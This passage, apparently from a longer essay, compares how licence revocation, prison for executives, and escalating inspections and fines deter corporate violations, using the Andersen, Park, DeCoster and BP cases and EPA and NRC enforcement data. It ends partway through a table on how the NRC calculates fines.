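The Andersen case is better evidence that licence loss incapacitates than that it deters. The rule against convicted auditors already existed when Andersen's staff shredded the documents, and it did not stop them. It is also unclear whether the rule destroyed the firm. Brickey says that clients were leaving before the March 2002 indictment and that Andersen expected to lose up to a quarter of its US revenue even without one. Samuel Buell, one of the prosecutors, says in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability*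 that the firm was unusually vulnerable because it was selling its reputation for honesty.

Andersen's collapse showed other firms what they could lose. Hamdani and Klement describe companies that waived legal privilege, helped prosecute their own executives and paid millions of dollars to avoid indictment. This shows how much firms fear such a penalty once they are under investigation, but not whether the fear prevents violations beforehand.

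Many lawyers concluded from the case that convicting a company would usually destroy it. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested this and found no publicly traded company that failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of the 51 convicted companies were still trading on the same stock exchange, 11 had merged or been bought on favourable terms, and four had failed for other reasons.

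Those companies may have been unusually likely to survive. Alexander and Arlen argue that prosecutors tend to avoid convicting firms that would lose their licences or government contracts as a result. Andersen was a partnership, so a study of publicly traded companies would not have included it. Markoff accepts that a conviction can endanger a company if it threatens the core business. His findings are therefore evidence against the idea that convictions usually destroy companies, but they are consistent with the view that losing a licence can do so.

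Evidence on deterring companies is generally weak. Laufer (2017), in *The Missing Account of Progressive Corporate Criminal Law*, says that systematic reviews have found no systematic evidence that deterrence of corporate crime works. The closest comparisons of licence loss with jail and fines come from studies of drink-driving, where the offenders are individuals.

### Whether firms believe the threat

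The main objection to relying on revocation is that firms may not expect a regulator to use it, because it harms so many other people. Workers lose their jobs, lenders lose money and customers lose a supplier. If a regulator shuts a nuclear reactor, for example, someone has to pay for replacement power.

Coffee expected a company facing a ruinous penalty to warn politicians and unions that plants would close, and expected them to press the court to be lenient. He describes a 1979 case in which the Federal Trade Commission had won a preliminary injunction against a company. After a plant closed and 1,500 workers lost their jobs, the Commission accepted the outcome it had gone to court to prevent.

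Prosecutors are cautious for similar reasons. A **deferred prosecution agreement** lets a company avoid conviction if it meets certain terms, often including paying a penalty and improving its compliance programme. According to figures that Alexander and Arlen cite for 2007 to 2011, prosecutors used these or similar agreements in 68 percent of fraud cases and 79 percent of money-laundering cases. Convictions in these cases often put licences or government contracts at risk, though the agency can usually waive even a ban that is mandatory by law.

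A severe penalty may deter less than a mild one if regulators rarely impose it. If losing a licence costs a firm $1 billion and the regulator revokes the licences of one in 50 violators it catches, the expected loss for a firm that gets caught is $20 million. If the regulator instead fines half of them $50 million each, the expected loss is $25 million.

A regulator can make the threat more believable by suspending only part of a business or suspending it for a limited time. Ainslie (2006), in *Indicting Corporations Revisited*, argues that tough civil sanctions can target the "renegade parts" of a firm, with far less harm to innocent people than prosecuting the whole firm. Brickey gives two examples from accounting. A 1993 settlement with Connecticut barred Andersen from one type of real-estate work in the state for two years and from state contracts for one. A decade later, the SEC sought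 to bar Ernst & Young from taking on new public audit clients for six months, which would have let existing clients keep their auditor.

Suppose a ban on new clients costs a firm $100 million, and the regulator imposes it on half the violators it catches. The expected loss is then $50 million, more than twice the expected loss from revocation, which is rarely used. The regulator can also repeat or lengthen the ban, so a firm that has already been banned still has something to lose.

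Such a ban lacks some of the advantages of revocation, however. The firm loses less, so the ban does even less to overcome the deterrence trap when detection is rare. The firm can also keep violating in the part of the business that stays open. And if customers have no other supplier, even a short suspension may harm them too much for a regulator to threaten it convincingly. Partial suspension is most useful where customers can wait or go elsewhere, and where the regulator can separate the dangerous activity from the rest of the firm's work.

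## The case that prison for individuals deters most

Fines, suspension and revocation usually fall on the company, while the executive who took the risk may have left with the bonus. Supporters of prison want a threat that still applies to that executive after leaving the company.

Suppose an executive will earn a $2 million bonus if she launches a product without a required safety test. The regulator has a 30 percent chance of finding out, in which case the company loses $500 million. She owns 0.1 percent of the shares, so her own expected loss is $150,000, or nothing if she sells them and leaves before it finds out. A personal fine of $10 million would cost her an expected $3 million, but only if she pays it herself. Her employer may reimburse her and recover the money by raising prices.

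Nobody else can serve a prison sentence for her. If she would give up $10 million to stay out of prison, a 30 percent chance of going there is as bad for her as losing $3 million, so she runs the test. The company could offer her more than $1 million on top of the bonus to take the risk, but the offer would make the violation more expensive for the company and would be strong evidence against both her and the company.

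Delay weakens every penalty of this kind. Levi (2010), in *Serious tax fraud and noncompliance*, a review of research on criminal and civil responses to tax evasion, points out that bonuses and share prices may rise at once, while investigators arrive years later. Prison at least still punishes an executive who has changed jobs by then.

A conviction also brings public blame. When Levi wrote, tax authorities did not publish their civil penalties, so an evader who could afford to settle also avoided publicity. A criminal record is harder to escape, and in 2008 Britain refused entry to the American businesswoman Martha Stewart because of hers. Levi expects such a record to hurt respectable people most, especially those who need a regulator's approval as a "fit and proper person" to run a bank or practise law. It matters much less to someone who can work through a front man.

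### Convicting the person in charge

Senior executives are hard to convict because a subordinate usually committed the violation. US food and drug law partly removes this obstacle. Under the **responsible-corporate-officer doctrine**, also called the Park doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the power to prevent or correct a violation and failed to, even without proof that the officer knew about it.

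The doctrine comes from two Supreme Court cases, both described in Chief Justice Burger's opinion in *United States v. Park* (1975). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company over misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943. Consumers could hardly protect themselves from a bad drug, so the Court put the risk on the person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger". It also said that Congress did not want firms to treat criminal penalties as a "license fee" for illegitimate business.

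John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about insanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and in March 1972 they found that some of the food there was still contaminated. Park said that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates", but almost the same people were responsible for both warehouses, and he admitted that the system was not working perfectly. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, for which he was fined $50 on each of five counts.

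The doctrine has limits. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had authority over the problem, so a job title alone is not enough for a conviction. If the officer produces some evidence that he was powerless to prevent the problem, the government must prove that he had the power to do so. The offence is a misdemeanour with a maximum of one year in prison. A first offender faces up to three years only if prosecutors prove intent to defraud or mislead.

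In *United States v. DeCoster* (Murphy, 2016), a federal appeals court considered prison under the doctrine. Jack DeCoster owned the Iowa egg producer Quality Egg, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella from contaminated eggs, which officials traced to the company. Both men pleaded guilty but said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. The court upheld their three-month sentences because the men knew or should have known about the risks and had failed to act.

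The court held that a conviction without guilty knowledge is constitutional for this type of offence partly because the penalty is "relatively small" and a misdemeanour does not gravely damage a person's reputation. This complicates the case for prison, because supporters value prison for its severity and stigma, and a legislature that increased either might have to require more proof.

### Usual sentences

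Daval, Avorn and Kesselheim (2022), in *Holding Pharmaceutical and Medical Device Executives Accountable as Responsible Corporate Officers*, searched for every such prosecution in the drug and device industries since 2000. They found 13 executives from six companies. Eleven pleaded guilty, and juries convicted the other two. Their sentences ranged from no jail time to nine months in jail.

Most of these executives had allegedly known about the misconduct or taken part in it, although the doctrine does not require this. The defence lawyers Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues found the same tendency in *The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* when they included food companies. The table gives four of their cases and one from the Justice Department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*, in which the chief executive pleaded guilty to a felony.

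| Company and violation | What prosecutors alleged about the executives | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue Pharma: misleading marketing of an opioid | No personal knowledge | Probation, community service and $34.5 million in combined payments |
| Gary Osborn's pharmacy: painkillers of the wrong strength | No knowledge | Five years' probation, brief home confinement and a $100,000 fine |
| Quality Egg: contaminated eggs | Knew of poor sanitation, but not that these eggs were contaminated | Three months in prison and a $100,000 fine each |
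| Synthes: unauthorised trials of bone cement | Knew of the trials and their dangers | Five to nine months in prison |
| Magellan: faulty lead tests | Knew of the fault and concealed it | One year of home detention and a $10,000 fine for the chief executive |

In these cases, nobody went to prison unless prosecutors had alleged some knowledge of what was wrong, and even then prison was not certain. The Magellan case involved inaccurate test results for thousands of children and other patients, and the company paid a $28.1 million fine, according to Johnson in *United States v. Winslow*. Prosecutors can get much longer sentences under other laws. Law360's *2 Ex-Telehealth Execs Sentenced For $100M Adderall Scheme* reports that a judge sentenced the founder of a telehealth company to six years for illegally distributing the stimulant Adderall online.

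### Few prosecutions, and often of the wrong people

The executive who skipped the safety test had a 30 percent chance of being caught. If prosecutors send only one in ten of those caught to prison, her chance of prison is 3 percent. She would then have to value her freedom at about $67 million for the threat to outweigh a $2 million bonus.

Real prosecutions may be rarer still. Of the 16 largest drug-company settlements over food and drug violations between 2000 and 2015, only Purdue's led to executives being convicted under the doctrine. Daval and colleagues conclude from the frequency of misconduct that the threat deters too little, if it deters at all. But prosecutors rarely carry out this threat, and a supporter of prison can reasonably answer that they should do so more often. Supporters of revocation can make the same argument for revocation, though.

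Lowering the standard of proof has not solved this. Daval and colleagues suggest that some prosecutors prefer cases of clear intent, are uncomfortable punishing people without it, or doubt that juries would convict. A 2025 executive order also discourages such prosecutions, calling criminal enforcement of strict-liability regulatory offences "generally disfavored", according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Enforcement Review* (2026). Prosecutions of executives continue, though. The owner of ScriptSourcing, a Florida company, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to causing misbranded drugs to enter interstate commerce, according to the Justice Department's *ScriptSourcing and CEO Plead Guilty, Others Indicted* (2026).

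Cost is another obstacle. *Criminal prosecution within responsive regulatory practice*, Valerie Braithwaite's 2010 reply to Levi, describes Project Wickenby, an Australian investigation of tax fraud by the wealthy. The project had a budget of A$305 million over seven years. By February 2010 it had led to charges against 57 people and brought in more than A$174 million in tax, though much of the work was auditing rather than prosecution.

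When prosecutors do charge individuals, they often charge junior ones. *Jobs and Punishment*, an article on public attitudes to white-collar crime, cites a finding that only about a third of deferred prosecution agreements with public companies led to charges against individuals, most of them middle- or low-ranking employees. Australia had a similar problem when it stepped up tax prosecutions in the early 2000s. Valerie Braithwaite reports that the defendants came mainly from the lower and middle classes, and that they noticed that wealthy people and corporations were absent. She thinks the prosecutors probably lacked the expertise for all but fairly simple cases.

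Scapegoating is unfair, and it also weakens deterrence, because an executive who expects a subordinate to take the blame has little to fear. In principle, the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine addresses this well, since Park could not escape liability by delegating. But as FDA Law Blog's *No Walk in the Park* (2022) points out, the basic food and drug misdemeanour applies to anyone who commits a violation, whatever their rank. Prosecutors can therefore still charge the warehouse manager instead of the president.

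### What people stop telling the regulator

The threat of prison can make violations harder to find. The mine inspectors John Braithwaite described learned about hidden dangers because safety directors trusted them. A safety director who might go to prison has a good reason to call a lawyer instead, and one whose boss might go to prison may be pressured to keep quiet. Suppose a regulator learns of half of all violations when firms talk freely and a tenth when they do not. If the threat of prison silences firms, the punishment has to be five times as severe to keep the expected penalty the same. The regulator also loses the chance to get a fault fixed before it hurts anyone.

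The case of the drug maker KV Pharmaceutical shows how this can happen. The company made oversized morphine tablets that were dangerously strong. According to prosecutors, when the chief executive, Marc Hermelin, found out, he told employees to write as little as possible about the problem. Bentivoglio and colleagues recount the case because it ended in a misdemeanour charge against him. The case does not prove that he acted out of fear of prison, as he also had a business to protect.

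In theory, the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine gives executives less reason to avoid bad news than ordinary criminal law does. If a crime requires knowledge, an executive is safer not knowing, but under the doctrine ignorance is no defence, so she has more reason to find out about the problem and fix it. Prosecutors weaken this incentive somewhat when they single out executives who knew. An executive who reads the sentences in the table could conclude that it is still safer not to ask.

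Levi worries less about cooperation with people who planned a fraud from the start. He argues that graduated sanctions are bound to fail against a business that could not survive if it paid its taxes, and may give it more time to steal. He wants authorities to close such businesses as early as the law allows, by civil or criminal means. He distinguishes these planned frauds from those of people who start out honest, including owners who slide into deception while trying to save a failing firm.

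Valerie Braithwaite agrees that tax authorities settle too many serious cases in private. She blames authorities that lack the legal power, political support or money to prosecute, and so run enforcement pyramids without tops. She would also let an investigator with evidence of a carefully planned fraud start well up the pyramid.

But she does not want prosecution to become routine. One Australian offender admitted the offence to a tax officer and waited five years for a summons. Tax authorities also need good relations with the financial industry to hear about new avoidance schemes before thousands of people buy them. Without this information, they can make little use of their power to prosecute. She would keep prosecution as the default for firms that refuse to put things right, and offer a quicker resolution to people who admit what they did, if the offence is not too serious.

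Some evidence suggests that fear can make people disclose wrongdoing if they have a safe way to do so. In 2009, while the US tax authority was pursuing Americans with secret accounts at the Swiss bank UBS and elsewhere, about 14,700 people disclosed their accounts to avoid possible prosecution, compared with fewer than 100 in 2008. Levi cautions that nobody can tell whether they feared prison or large financial penalties more. Neither threat had stopped them from hiding the money, probably because they thought they were unlikely to be caught.

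An offer of leniency is harder to make when several agencies can punish the same conduct. Scholz warns that overlapping enforcement powers make cooperation difficult to sustain. An inspector may promise a plant manager leniency, but the manager still has to worry that a prosecutor in another office, who made no such promise, will bring charges.

### Prison or the loss of a career

The case for prison overlaps with the case for licence loss, because a conviction can also end a person's right to work. The three Purdue executives avoided prison, but the government then excluded them from federal health programmes. According to an account on Mondaq, this was the most significant consequence for them. Daval and colleagues found exclusions of up to 12 years. An executive who earns $1 million a year and cannot find similar work elsewhere would lose up to $12 million, which may well frighten her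 more than a few months in prison.

A work ban, the personal version of revocation, still applies if the executive changes employers. No company can serve it for her, although a company could compensate her for the lost income. It also keeps her out of the work for longer than the usual prison term would. If work bans account for most of the deterrence, a regulator could get much of the benefit without a criminal trial. Interviews with imprisoned Australian tax offenders give this some support. Levi reports that economic and informal penalties affected them more than imprisonment did. But they had already offended, so they are a poor guide to people deterred by the threat of prison.

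To separate the two effects, researchers would need cases in which only one threat changed. A regulator might gain the power to ban executives while prosecutions continued at the same rate, or prosecutors might start seeking prison in an industry where a conviction does not affect anyone's right to work. Comparing executives of different ages could also help, because a ban matters little to an executive who is about to retire, while prison is about as bad for her as for a younger colleague. If a new law introduced both penalties and younger executives changed their behaviour much more than older ones, the ban would probably account for most of the effect. The chance of detection would have to stay the same in every comparison.

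Levi suggests a randomised trial in which a tax authority prosecutes some serious cases and handles similar ones without prosecution. This could show what happens to the offenders afterwards, but not how the policy affects other taxpayers, because they would hear about both groups. He thinks researchers would have to try the two policies at different times to measure the effect on other taxpayers.

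Levi, writing in 2010, had found no sound study that directly compared civil and criminal sanctions for tax fraud. The economist Jeffrey Dubin came nearest, using data from US states for 1988 to 2001 to estimate that prison and probation influenced taxpayers more than fines did. In his simulations, doubling the number of criminal tax and money-laundering sentences raised assessed tax by $16.0 billion, while doubling the audit rate raised it by $21.7 billion. Levi considers the statistical evidence too weak to show that prosecution did more than extra audits would. Doubling audits and doubling sentences would also cost very different amounts, so the totals do not show which is a better use of a regulator's money.

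## The case that inspections and rising fines deter most

In Dubin's simulations, extra audits raised more tax than extra criminal sentences. This points to a third view, that the middle of the pyramid deters firms most. Inspectors visit regularly, and fines rise if a firm leaves a problem unfixed. On this view, few managers think much about prison or closure because neither happens often. EPA is a good case for testing this, since it seldom revokes permits and prosecutes very few of the firms it regulates.

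### EPA's ladder in numbers

EPA's enforcement escalates from a notice of violation to an administrative order, an administrative penalty, a lawsuit that usually ends in a consent decree, and a criminal referral. The table, based on EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026), shows how often the agency used its main tools in three fiscal years, each ending in September.

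| | 2016 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | 9,462 | 8,611 | 8,296 |
| Administrative compliance orders | 881 | 707 | 971 |
| Administrative penalty orders | 1,369 | 1,084 | 1,107 |
| Civil court cases concluded | 104 | 60 | 49 |
| Criminal defendants charged | 183 | 121 | 156 |

In 2025, 49 EPA civil cases ended in court, the fewest in ten years. EPA closed 42 times as many with an administrative order. The report gives no count of revoked permits, and state agencies issue most environmental permits anyway.

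Civil penalties totalled $652 million in 2025, but $449 million of that came from one company, the truck maker Hino, which had falsified emissions data for years. Firms also agreed to spend $6.4 billion on repairs and equipment, about ten times the penalties. The law already required much of this spending, so the extra cost of violating has to come mainly from the penalty.

EPA presents 2025 as a strong year, with more civil cases concluded than in any of the previous eight years, but its critics disagree. On-site inspections fell by 4 percent from 2024, while off-site checks, such as reviews of records, rose by 43 percent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped* reports a 36 percent fall in inspections for toxic substances. EDGI, a watchdog group that tracks federal environmental data, calculates that 71 percent of the cases EPA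 both began and settled in the administration's first year, to January 2026, carried no penalty. The criminal figures are weak evidence of a tougher policy, because three-quarters of the 61 criminal cases that Inside Climate News counted in the courts began before the administration took office.

### High priority violators

In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) use a large Texas oil refinery to illustrate enforcement under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. In 2011, a valve was wrongly closed during work at the refinery. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other pollutants, and the refinery became a **high priority violator**. The next year, it was fined twice as much for a small release as it had been for similar earlier ones. The extra scrutiny and higher fines continued until the refinery had made two separate investments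 in pollution control and monitoring. It returned to ordinary treatment in 2013.

A plant could enter this status by committing one serious violation, such as building a major source of pollution without the required permit, or by being a "chronic or recalcitrant violator". It then faced more frequent inspections, larger fines and fixed deadlines. To leave, it had to resolve every violation, including minor ones that would not have put it there. EPA kept a watch list of plants that took too long to do so, and publishing the list seems to have brought them unwelcome attention from local politicians and campaigners. In 2014 the agency narrowed the criteria and dropped the watch list, so the evidence below concerns the older rules.

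Carrigan and Harrington call this kind of policy "targeting". They warn that it gives regulators more discretion, which makes them easier for interest groups to pressure. Under the Clean Air Act, average fines were about 13 times higher for high-priority violators than for ordinary ones, although the high-priority violators' pollution did only 1.7 times as much damage.

### How much escalation is worth

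An example shows why a regulator might want fines to rise so steeply. Suppose a plant's filter breaks and a repair costs $60,000. The regulator fines the plant $40,000 this year and will fine it another $40,000 next year if the filter is still broken. Repairing the filter would save only the second fine, so the plant pays both and keeps polluting. If the regulator instead charges $10,000 this year and $70,000 next year, the repair saves $70,000 and the plant makes it. The maximum total fine is $80,000 under both policies, but under the second the regulator collects only $10,000 and the pollution stops. Harrington's model relies on a similar effect.

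Blundell and colleagues studied EPA records from 2007 to 2013 on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors. Of these plants, 88 percent were never in violation, and only 4 percent became high priority violators. Ordinary violators invested in pollution control in about 5 percent of quarters, and high priority violators in 17.5 percent. A high priority violator that had invested in the previous quarter had a 49 percent chance of returning to full compliance. Those that had not invested remained high priority violators.

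In the model, a plant in violation decides each quarter whether to invest now or wait, weighing the cost of investing against the inspections, fines and further violations it can expect if it waits. The regulator in the model inspects and fines plants as often as the real one did, given their region, industry and history, rather than pursuing aims of its own. Blundell and colleagues then estimated the costs that would lead plants in the model to invest about as often as real plants had, allowing different plants to have different costs. For the largest group, 44 percent of plants, investing was about as bad as paying a $450,000 fine, and an inspection about as bad as a $37,400 fine.

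Using these costs, they could change the fines and see how the plants in the model responded. All amounts in the table are averages per plant per quarter.

| Policy | Fines | Pollution damage | Plants with high priority status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Same fine for all violators, total damage unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
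| Double fines for high priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |
| Fines equal to the extra damage from violating | $55,240 | $1.32 million | 1.7% |

If EPA stopped treating repeat violators more severely but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164 percent. To keep damage where it was, EPA would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. In the first case, plants would invest almost as often, in 0.47 percent of quarters instead of 0.54 percent, so the damage seems to depend more on which plants invest and how soon. Without escalation, damage would roughly double at power plants and other utilities and quadruple in mining.

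Doubling the fines for high priority violators, by contrast, would cut damage by only 3.3 percent, since fines already rose steeply. Charging violators for all the extra damage they do would cut pollution by 14 percent, but fines would be 173 times as high as they were. Escalation is therefore best understood as a way to make modest fines deter more. A regulator that could impose enormous fines freely would not need it, but legal caps, bankruptcy and political pressure constrain EPA.

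All of these results come from simulation, since EPA never treated first-time and repeat violators alike. The 164 percent estimate is also imprecise, and judging by its standard error, the true rise could very roughly be anything from 10 to 300 percent. When the simulations remove escalation, they take away both the higher fines and any separate harm from high priority status, such as damage to a plant's reputation. They leave the inspection rules unchanged, so high priority violators still get more inspections. The results therefore combine the effect of rising fines with that of the status itself, and leave out the effect of extra inspections.

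### How a fine at one mill affected others

Blundell and colleagues looked at how plants respond to their own record, but fines can also influence firms that have never paid one. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) measured this effect at 217 large pulp and paper mills, which had to report their own discharges every month. Between 1988 and 1996, the mills violated the limits on two common pollutants 423 times. Regulators responded with 24 fines, averaging $48,000, and 44 formal orders and notices that carried no fine.

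In the year after a fine, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds at mills across the state. Almost all of this drop came from a change in the regulator's reputation, and the fined mill improved only slightly more than the others. The effect shrank to about 27 percent in the second year, too little to distinguish from chance. An extra inspection also reduced violations at the inspected mill, but by much less than a fine did. Formal orders and notices had no detectable effect at any mill.

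Two-thirds is a surprisingly large effect for one fine. False reporting probably doesn't explain it, because mills reported about as many violations with an inspector present as without one, even after a recent fine. Regulators probably weren't just issuing fines after unusually bad spells, when violations were about to fall anyway, because such spells lasted about three months and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. But a state that issues a fine may also be becoming stricter in other ways, which is harder to rule out. The estimate also rests on only 24 fines, from eight of the 23 regulators.

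If the result holds outside the paper industry, the recent rise in EPA settlements without penalties should worry supporters of the pyramid's middle tier. A compliance order may still get one plant to fix its equipment, but it gives other plants little reason to check theirs.

### What managers remember

A fine can deter other firms only if they hear about it. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 firms in the same industries, and mostly the same states, as eight serious cases that EPA had publicised in 2000. In one case, the vice-president of a Denver metal plater let zinc, cadmium and other metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings in ten years. The case ended in a $250,000 fine and a twelve-month jail sentence. In another, a steel company agreed to a $9 million penalty and $85 million of new pollution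 controls.

Only 42 percent of the managers recognised the case from their own industry. But 89 percent remembered at least one fine against another company, and 63 percent said their firm had at some point acted in response to such news. More than half had reviewed their environmental programmes, and 32 percent had installed new equipment.

The managers knew little about the penalties, though. When the researchers described the case and asked how large the fine might be, 68 percent of those who gave an estimate underestimated it by a factor of about ten. Managers who thought detection and a fine were likely, or who expected a larger fine, were no more likely to have acted than the rest. This counts against the formula *p* × *S* > *B*, which assumes that firms respond to the likelihood and size of the penalty.

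Thornton and colleagues think that most firms already intend to comply. For these firms, news of a fine is a reminder to check their own equipment and routines. It also reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught, which Bowles thought his 75 percent needed to know. The same explanation could fit the paper mills, where violations depended partly on maintenance and attention, because a reminder would help the fined mill and its neighbours about equally.

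The survey is weaker evidence than the mill records because the managers described their own firms' good behaviour. They also estimated the risks for an imaginary violator, which may be different from the risks they saw for themselves.

### Why EPA rarely closes a plant

EPA avoids revoking permits partly because doing so would harm workers and customers. Some plants, such as a city's sewage works, are also indispensable. Most of the sewage-plant managers in the survey thought penalties could never close a facility like theirs. Blundell and colleagues add that EPA would lose political support for itself and the Clean Air Act if it drove plants out of business over small infractions. Revocation can also be slow, so a consent decree that requires a new filter will often reduce pollution sooner.

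Suspension and debarment from federal contracts give EPA a partial substitute. If a court convicts a firm under the main criminal provisions of the Clean Water Act or the Clean Air Act, the facility where the violation occurred automatically becomes ineligible for federal contracts until EPA certifies that the firm has corrected the problem. EPA can also bar an entire company at its discretion.

The best-known case is BP. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and started the largest marine oil spill in US history. In November 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter and other crimes and to pay $4 billion. Later that month EPA suspended the company from new federal contracts, citing a "lack of business integrity". BP was a large supplier of fuel to the US military, and the suspension also kept it from getting new drilling leases in the Gulf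 of Mexico. BP sued EPA in August 2013. They settled in March 2014, and EPA lifted the suspension in return for five years of ethics, safety and governance requirements, checked by an independent auditor. Within a week BP was bidding for leases again.

BP kept producing oil during the suspension and kept its existing contracts and leases. In that respect the suspension resembled the ban on new audit clients that the SEC sought for Ernst & Young. EPA could offer to lift it in exchange for changes in how BP was run, without cutting off the company's workers or existing customers. But the suspension came 31 months after the explosion, which weakened it as a deterrent, and the threat of one would not deter a company that has no government customers and needs no federal leases, such as a small plating shop.

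### Whether small fines work on their own

The fines at the paper mills look too small to explain their effect. The 24 fines come to about $2,700 per violation when spread over all 423 violations, which is very little for a large mill. Even a mill that expected a fine every time would risk only about $48,000 per violation. The fines must have worked partly as a reminder, through bad publicity, or because managers expected something worse to follow.

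Larger fines for repeat violators do seem to matter. In the Clean Air Act simulations, the same total in fines achieves far more when repeat violators pay most of it, although part of that gain comes from the other burdens of high priority status. By contrast, 56 warnings to the Denver plater achieved nothing.

There is less evidence that firms obey because they fear the most severe sanctions. A formal order brings a mill a step closer to court, so if mills had feared those sanctions, the orders should have had some effect. For the largest group of plants in the Clean Air Act study, a quarter as a high priority violator was only about as bad as a $5,600 fine, once the model had accounted separately for fines and inspections.

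Plants' response to fines may partly reflect fear of what the regulator will do next, however. Blundell and colleagues compared their $450,000 estimate with a separate survey, in which plants that bought air-pollution equipment spent $1.1 million on average. On that comparison, a dollar of fines costs a plant about $2.40. The extra $1.40 could be legal fees or damage to the plant's reputation, but it could also include that fear. Managers may have personal reasons to worry as well. *An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* found that the strongest influences on how managers said they would act in hypothetical environmental offences were credible legal sanctions and the risk that people who mattered to them at work would find out.

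One result in the survey by Thornton and colleagues supports the most severe sanctions. Half the managers thought there was no chance that penalties would lead to a plant closing, yet fear of closure was the only perceived risk associated with having taken action. Electroplaters account for much of this link, which is not statistically significant without them. They also thought jail far more likely than other managers did, but the analysis left out the risk of jail, so they may have feared closure, jail or both.

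The threat of prison also supports the fines indirectly. Regulators learned of the mills' violations mostly from the mills' own monthly reports. Shimshack and Ward point out that employees who falsify such reports can go to jail, which gives them a strong reason to be honest. A mill that could safely falsify its reports would have little reason to worry about a $48,000 fine.

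## How the US nuclear regulator escalates

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses US reactors and other civilian users of radioactive material. Unlike EPA, which rarely stops a plant from operating, the NRC has kept reactors shut for two years at a time. The two shutdowns described below cost the owners at least a hundred times as much as the NRC's fines. The agency's record is therefore a useful test of whether firms worry most about their licence, prison, or the next inspection and fine.

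The NRC uses two scales. On the first, staff rank violations by severity and respond with notices, fines and orders. On the second, which applies only to reactors, they rank inspection findings by risk. As a reactor's findings get worse, the NRC inspects it more and eventually shuts it down.

### Severity levels

Under the NRC's Enforcement Policy, staff assign each violation to one of four levels, based on the harm it caused or could have caused. The table follows the draft text that Crowell (2025) approved with some edits in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009*, before the NRC adopted the latest revision of the policy.

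| Level | Actual or possible consequences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Serious | A safety system failed when the plant needed it |
| II | Significant | A safety system could not have worked for an extended period |
| III | Moderate | A safety system could not have worked for a fairly short period |
| IV | Slight, but more than minor | A reporting lapse that would probably not have changed an NRC decision |

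Dishonesty can raise a violation's severity level even if nobody was in danger. A violation is typically at least Level III if it was wilful, or if the licensee's officials obstructed the NRC and probably changed its decision. The agency depends on complete and accurate records from the firms it regulates, much as the water regulators depend on the paper mills' monthly reports.

Licensees must correct minor violations, but the NRC takes no action over them. A Level IV violation usually becomes a **non-cited violation**, which inspectors describe in their report along with the firm's planned repairs. At Level III and above, the agency issues a notice of violation and considers a fine. The legal maximum is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026*. Orders rank above fines and can change, suspend or revoke a licence or bar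 a person from the industry. The NRC refers suspected crimes to the Justice Department, under guidance it updated after the 2025 executive order on criminal enforcement.

Some orders are settlements. At Curium, a maker of medical isotopes, a shipping cask left a shielded room with a highly contaminated part inside and spread contamination across the site. The NRC identified ten apparent violations. After mediation in 2024, the NRC agreed not to cite or fine the company, and Curium agreed to make wide-ranging changes to its procedures. These terms were set out in a **confirmatory order**, the NRC's version of a consent order.

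Fines are few and small. In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated actions, a category that covers notices at Level III or above, their equivalents on the reactor scale, fines and orders. Fifty-six were notices without a fine, and 12 carried fines totalling $203,400, an average of about $17,000. None of the fines was for a reactor. These figures come from *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The NRC regards the large share of notices without fines as a success, because firms can usually avoid a fine by finding and fixing their own violations.

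### How the NRC sets a fine

In May 2023, Holtec, a company that dismantles closed reactors, shipped a radioactive cutting tool in a reinforced plastic bag from its Oyster Creek site in New Jersey to its Indian Point site in New York. Staff at Oyster Creek measured a radiation dose rate of 120 millirem per hour at the surface, below the limit of 200, then strapped the bag down without measuring again. Staff at Indian Point measured 450. In its penalty letter, *Oyster Creek Nuclear Generating Station* (2023), the NRC classified the violation as Level III and went through four steps.

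1. **Base amount.** This depends on the severity level and the type of licensee. Oyster Creek had already moved all its fuel into storage, so the NRC used the figure for a spent-fuel store, $43,750.
2. **Past record.** The NRC checks for other escalated actions in the previous two years. Holtec had one, over security. It pointed out that the earlier incident was almost two years old and that it had no previous shipping violations, despite making about 200 radioactive shipments a year. The NRC started the clock in July 2021, when inspectors had told the company about the security problem, and it counts past actions on any subject.
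3. **Credit for identification.** Holtec said its own staff at Indian Point had found the problem. The NRC refused credit because the package had already travelled on public roads, and a proper check at Oyster Creek would have caught it. The staff at Indian Point had also failed to recognise it as a violation at first.
4. **Credit for correction.** Holtec had rewritten its procedures to require a final measurement after strapping, and it planned more training. The NRC gave it credit.

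For a firm with a recent record, the two credits normally decide the fine:

| | Credit for correction | No credit for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for identification | None | $43,750 |
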